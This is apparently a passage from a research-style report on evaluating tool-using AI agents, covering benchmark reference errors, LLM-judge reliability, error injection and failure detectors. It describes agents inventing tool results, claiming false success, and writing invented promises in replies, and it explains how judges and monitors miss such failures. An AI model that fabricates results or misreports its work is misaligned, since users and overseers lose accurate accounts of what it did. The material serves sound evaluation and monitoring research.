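| o3-mini | 77.1% | 54.3% | 48.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3% | 71.2% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.3% | 74.2% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 56.5% | 60.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 47.1% | 68.3% | 30.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7% | 52.6% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.6% | 63.4% | 29.4% |

Each row covers 306 runs, except the o3-mini row, which covers 35. Gemini 2.0 Flash executed no tool in 94% of its runs and often invented a result. An invented forecast for Mumbai still contains the word "weather", so it passes a word-matching check.

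Reference solutions can be wrong too. The benchmark also stored a reference sequence of calls for each task, and in 360 of 945 tasks (38%) this sequence contradicted the request. Often, the program that generated the tasks had drawn one random value, such as a product number, for the request and a different one for the solution. Gurram instead derived the correct calls from the requests. Scoring against the stored sequences would have lowered the models' overall accuracy from 46.8% to 27.5%.

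Human labels can have the same problem. Three people labelled 100 runs and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.877), but they saw the same uninformative references as the judges. The validator's verdict differed from their majority label on 18 runs. Gurram checked those 18 against the correct tool results and found that the validator was right on 16 and the other two were ambiguous. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool.

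Validators also need checking. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat et al., 2026), three experts reviewed 496 runs from four tool-use benchmarks and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them (18.5%). Two of the benchmarks, BFCL and τ²-bench, score runs mainly with ordinary code. Their error rates were 20% and 10%, respectively.

In one τ²-bench task, a customer cancelled two flight bookings and asked what the remaining ones cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the benchmark failed it because the reply did not contain "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In another task, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the request to a person without returning anything. The benchmark passed this run because the records had not changed and no rule required a return.

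### How reliable LLM judges are

For many tests, code can't compute the correct result, so developers use an LLM judge to label the runs. Gurram tried 17 combinations of judge and prompt on the 100 human-labelled runs, and their agreement with the human majority ranged from a kappa of 0.21 to 0.72. Changing only the prompt changed a single judge's kappa by 0.23 to 0.39. Gurram wrote the best prompt after looking at these runs, so its kappa would probably be lower than 0.72 on new ones. The human labels were often wrong, so these figures don't measure the judges' accuracy.

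Agreement given as a percentage can be misleading. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a judge and a deterministic check both decided whether tool results supported an agent's answer. They agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces. But the judge accepted only 6.4% of the answers and the code 20.9%, so they would have agreed on most traces by chance:

```
chance agreement = 0.064 × 0.209 + 0.936 × 0.791 = 0.754
kappa            = (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754) = 0.09
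```

Other audits reach different conclusions about how reliable judges are. In two of the benchmarks that Vaghasiya and colleagues examined, LLM judges agreed with the experts on 87% of runs (MCP-Atlas) and 69% (LiveMCPBench). Repeating the whole LiveMCPBench test 23 times with the same agent gave scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of that spread comes from the agent, but the judge also writes a new list of criteria every time.

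*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports the most negative result. It studies false success, where an agent says it has finished a task but the records show otherwise. Five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini, tried to tell false successes from real ones on τ²-bench. None had an AUROC above 0.65 with any prompt, even when some of them had the full task specification. The judges tended to treat confident wording as evidence of success. On AppWorld, where they saw only the sequence of calls, the best AUROC was 0.54.

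*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports more favourable results from comparing 30 judges on 931 runs by agents that operate phones. On each of four sets of tasks, the judge that had done best on the five other sets judged 86% to 92% of runs correctly. Phone screenshots often show whether the agent succeeded, but the errors included cases where the screenshots didn't show this, such as when an item was deleted from a database.

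Much of the difference between these audits probably comes from what the judge can see. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judges Follow the Reference* with seven judges of tool-call arguments. They cut each tool result to its first 1,000 characters, as developers often do to save space. The judges accepted correct values 56 to 81 percentage points less often when those values were in the missing text than when they were visible. When a wrong value was visible and the right one was not, the four judges tested this way preferred the wrong one.

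In the shop, such a judge might reject a correct refund because the order number was near the end of a long lookup. Ma and colleagues largely solved the problem by having another model read the full history and write down the expected value before the judge saw the call. In the test with hidden values, this raised the judges' AUROC from at most 0.49 to at least 0.98. A developer should test a judge with exactly the input it will get in use, including any cuts.

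*Skill Coverage* (2026) describes a sensible order for validating a judge. Two people first label the same sample independently, which tests whether the criteria are clear enough. The judge then labels that sample, and the researchers compare the results before freezing the prompt and using it on the rest. Gurram's experience suggests also giving the human labelers the correct tool results.

### One wrong argument, with and without

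Error injection produces failures whose cause is known. Gurram used it to measure how much harm one wrong argument does. After the agent wrote its first tool call, the harness replaced one argument with a valid but wrong value, such as Manchester for London. In that case, the agent received the weather for Manchester and carried on.

Gurram paired each of these runs with a run of the same task by the same model without the replacement. The agents failed about half of the tasks even without it, so using only the error rate after injection would attribute all of those failures to the replacement. Comparing different sets of tasks could confuse the replacement's effect with differences in the tasks' difficulty.

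Across 1,085 pairs of runs from seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% without the wrong argument to 74.5% with it. In 286 pairs, only the run with the wrong argument failed. In 47, only the run without it failed, presumably because of ordinary variation between runs.

Many injected values had little chance to do harm because the agent's call was otherwise malformed or never ran. Gurram therefore looked separately at 376 pairs where the agent given the wrong argument had actually run a tool and all its calls had passed validation. In these pairs, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. This result describes what happens when a wrong argument gets through, but it is weaker evidence of causation because Gurram selected the pairs by what happened after the injection.

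The scoring method changed the result completely:

| Scoring method | Change in error rate, all pairs | Change where calls ran cleanly |
|---|---|---|
| Validator | +22.0 points | +44.7 points |
| Majority of three LLM judges | +2.5 points | +9.6 points |
| Word matching | −3.2 points | −9.6 points |

The judges marked about two thirds of the answers wrong even without the injection, so few answers could change from right to wrong. A developer who relied on the judges might have concluded that wrong arguments hardly matter. When the answers were scored by word matching, wrong arguments even seemed to help.

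Two models looked robust because they often executed no tool call that could be corrupted. Gemini 2.0 Flash's error rate rose by only 0.6 points, but it executed no tool in 165 of its 175 injected runs, and it failed about 95% of the tasks with or without an injected error. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose by 2.9 points, and it executed no call in 95 of its 175 runs. A test of this kind should report how often the injected error took effect.

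The size of the effect may differ for other agents. The tools were simulated, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the test used only one harness, which did not show the models the tools' schemas. Adding the schemas raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on normal runs from 28.2% to 54.5%. Gurram also developed the validator while looking at some of the same data. Unlike in real errors, the agent had asked for the right city. An agent that chose the wrong city itself might be less likely to notice.

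Tests with injected errors can also make an agent seem to have ignored evidence that it had not yet seen. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) put false information into tool results in 1,191 runs. In 44 of these runs, the agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared at some point, but the evidence appeared before the agent first used the information in only 17 of the 44. For example, if a payment tool falsely reports success, an agent that believes the report has ignored evidence only if it had already seen a ledger that contradicted the report.

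### Pairing each fault with its clean run

Pairing is just as useful for testing a detector. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated refund desk with 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones. Each faulty run is a copy of a correct run with one change, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. The main measure is:

```
discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged
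```

| Detector | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that sees only the request and reply (Qwen2.5-14B) | 61% | 33% | 16 points |
| Judge told to check every step (Qwen2.5-14B) | 86% | 0% | 83 points |
| Judge told to check every step (Llama-3.1-8B) | 99% | 100% | −1 point |
| Eight fixed rules | 67% | 0% | 60 points |

Discrimination differs slightly from the gap between the other two columns because some clean originals were not in the test. The Llama judge has the highest recall but is useless because it flags nearly everything.

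Four of the six fault types leave the reply unchanged, so the judge that sees only the reply gets the same text for the faulty run and the clean one. It flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged their clean originals just as often. Its recall on these faults came entirely from its tendency to flag certain kinds of request.

Recall also needs a separate figure for each type of error. The Qwen judge that checked every step caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged, but only 9 of the 50 that were invented promises in the reply. It missed "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no subscription appeared in the run. Eight of the nine catches involved the same sentence about a voucher, so the 18% recall on invented promises may overstate how well the judge would do on new wording.

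### Whether injected errors resemble natural ones

A detector that catches injected errors may still miss errors the agent makes on its own. Dubey's statistical monitor detected most injected loops and abrupt changes of goal. Dubey then collected 30 runs without injection, at a high sampling temperature, and 11 of them failed. The agent silently gave up in seven, invented counts in three, and mixed in unsupported search results in one.

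The monitor caught one of the three invented counts. Its AUROC on these runs was between 0.31 and 0.42, so the failed runs tended to look more normal than the successful ones. It also raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs, even after Dubey set the threshold using runs at the same temperature. Eleven failures are too few for a precise estimate, but these results don't support using the monitor on failures like these.

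Dubey planned a larger test of invented results and decided in advance that it would need at least 10 of them. The 55 new runs produced two, so Dubey drew no conclusion about detection. Setting a minimum beforehand is good practice because two cases can easily make a detector look successful.

The detection rate showed a similar drop in Mohammadi's refund desk tests. When Qwen2.5-14B acted as the agent, a rule-based checker found faults in 13 of 60 runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of those 13, compared with 44 of 50 injected early stops. In the 7 it missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that sounded like a solution, which never happened in the injected early stops.

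The choice of errors affects a detector's measured performance even when all of them are injected. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a detector that learns rules about tool results from healthy runs, such as that a price is always positive. The rules flagged 79.6% of a benchmark's faulty results and 1.4% of its correct ones. The paper then tested the detector on new faults, which were based on a published list of real incidents and written without knowledge of which kinds of rule the detector used. Detection fell to 46% for faults outside those kinds.

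Natural errors are not always harder to diagnose than injected ones. *DataTrace* (2026) tests agents that look for the cause of faults in data pipelines. GPT-5's first choice of cause was right for 43% of injected faults and 70% of real incidents, while GPT-5-mini's was right for 19% and 45%. GPT-4o-mini did about equally badly on both. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets, which is weak evidence that injected errors can be used to choose between detectors. There were only ten real incidents, and three models would rank in the same order by chance one time in six.

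Injected errors can also contain accidental clues, like the wording that let Xu and Gao's simple classifier find them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, propose five conditions for using injected errors as evidence:

1. The error corresponds to a documented kind of failure.
2. A simple rule based on how the data was made can't find it.
3. Injected and clean runs are otherwise similar.
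4. The labels do not depend on any detector.
5. A person confirms that the error is real.

Neither of their own two datasets with injected errors met all five criteria. In one, a rule that checked only for a side effect of the editing found every error. In a separate collection of agent configurations, the permission that a task needed was always listed first, so a rule that used only the order found all 510 unnecessary permissions without a false alarm.

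In the refund test, the wrong order number should therefore be a real one from the same lookup, and healthy runs should also include lookups that return several orders. If the shop always injected A-99, a detector could score perfectly by searching for "99".

We can sometimes measure how closely injected errors match real ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) collected 100 reasoning traces in which a model had made its own multiplication errors, and found that with enough samples, the injection program produced nearly all of those exact errors. This comparison is harder for refunds because the errors are more varied, but a shop could at least compare how often each type occurs among injected and real errors.

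### When failures are rare

Suppose a detector has 60% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, which is close to what Dubey measured for a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge. The shop runs it on 1,000 conversations:

| Failures in 1,000 runs | Failures flagged | Correct runs flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| 10 | 6 | about 50 | 11% |

In the second row, an employee has to read about nine conversations to find each real failure, and four failures still get through. To make half of the alarms right, the shop would have to lower the false-alarm rate to about 0.6% without losing recall:

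```
6 real failures flagged / 990 correct runs = 0.6%
```

Differences in base rates can also distort a comparison between detectors. Advani trained a simple classifier on word patterns in τ²-bench runs and compared it with the best judge. When each flagged 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of false successes and the judge found 13%. But the published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and 45% of the judge's. At a 45% base rate, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only about 22% of the false successes. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, and the classifier's lead on it is smaller (0.83 versus 0.64).

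Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, but with so few runs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of real runs were faulty, the judge's precision could be between 55% and 100%.

Measuring recall on natural failures takes a lot of manual review. If 10 in 1,000 runs fail, the shop would have to review about 1,000 random runs, including ones the detector had not flagged, to find 10 failures. If the detector had caught six of those 10, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from 26% to 88%. Injected errors are therefore still useful for finding which types of error a detector misses, since they take less work to review. The shop needs the random sample to estimate how common failures are.

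### Unseen tasks and other models

Advani tested the τ²-bench classifier on several kinds of new data:

| Test runs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Random runs, on tasks that also appear in training | 0.94 |
| A model not in training | 0.91 |
| Tasks not in training | 0.83 |
| Airline runs after training on retail, or the reverse | 0.67 |

A random split would have greatly overstated the classifier's performance, because the classifier had learned the vocabulary of particular tasks. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain, a simpler version scored between 0.79 and 0.83. A shop that buys a detector developed for airlines should expect to label some of its own runs.

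A judge that needs no training can have the same problem. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues mathematically that a judge's error rates depend on the runs it reads, so a developer can't generally assume they will hold for another agent. If a new agent writes longer or more confident replies, the old false-alarm rate may no longer apply. The paper recommends having people check a random sample of the new agent's runs, though its authors have not yet tested the full procedure with live judges.

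The software that runs the judge can also affect its verdicts. Mohammadi repeated the reply-only test two months later with the same model and prompt but a newer version of that software. The judge changed its verdict on 111 of 400 runs, and its recall on faults that left the reply unchanged fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. A team should keep its labelled runs and retest the detector on them after every update to the agent, the judge or the software that runs either.
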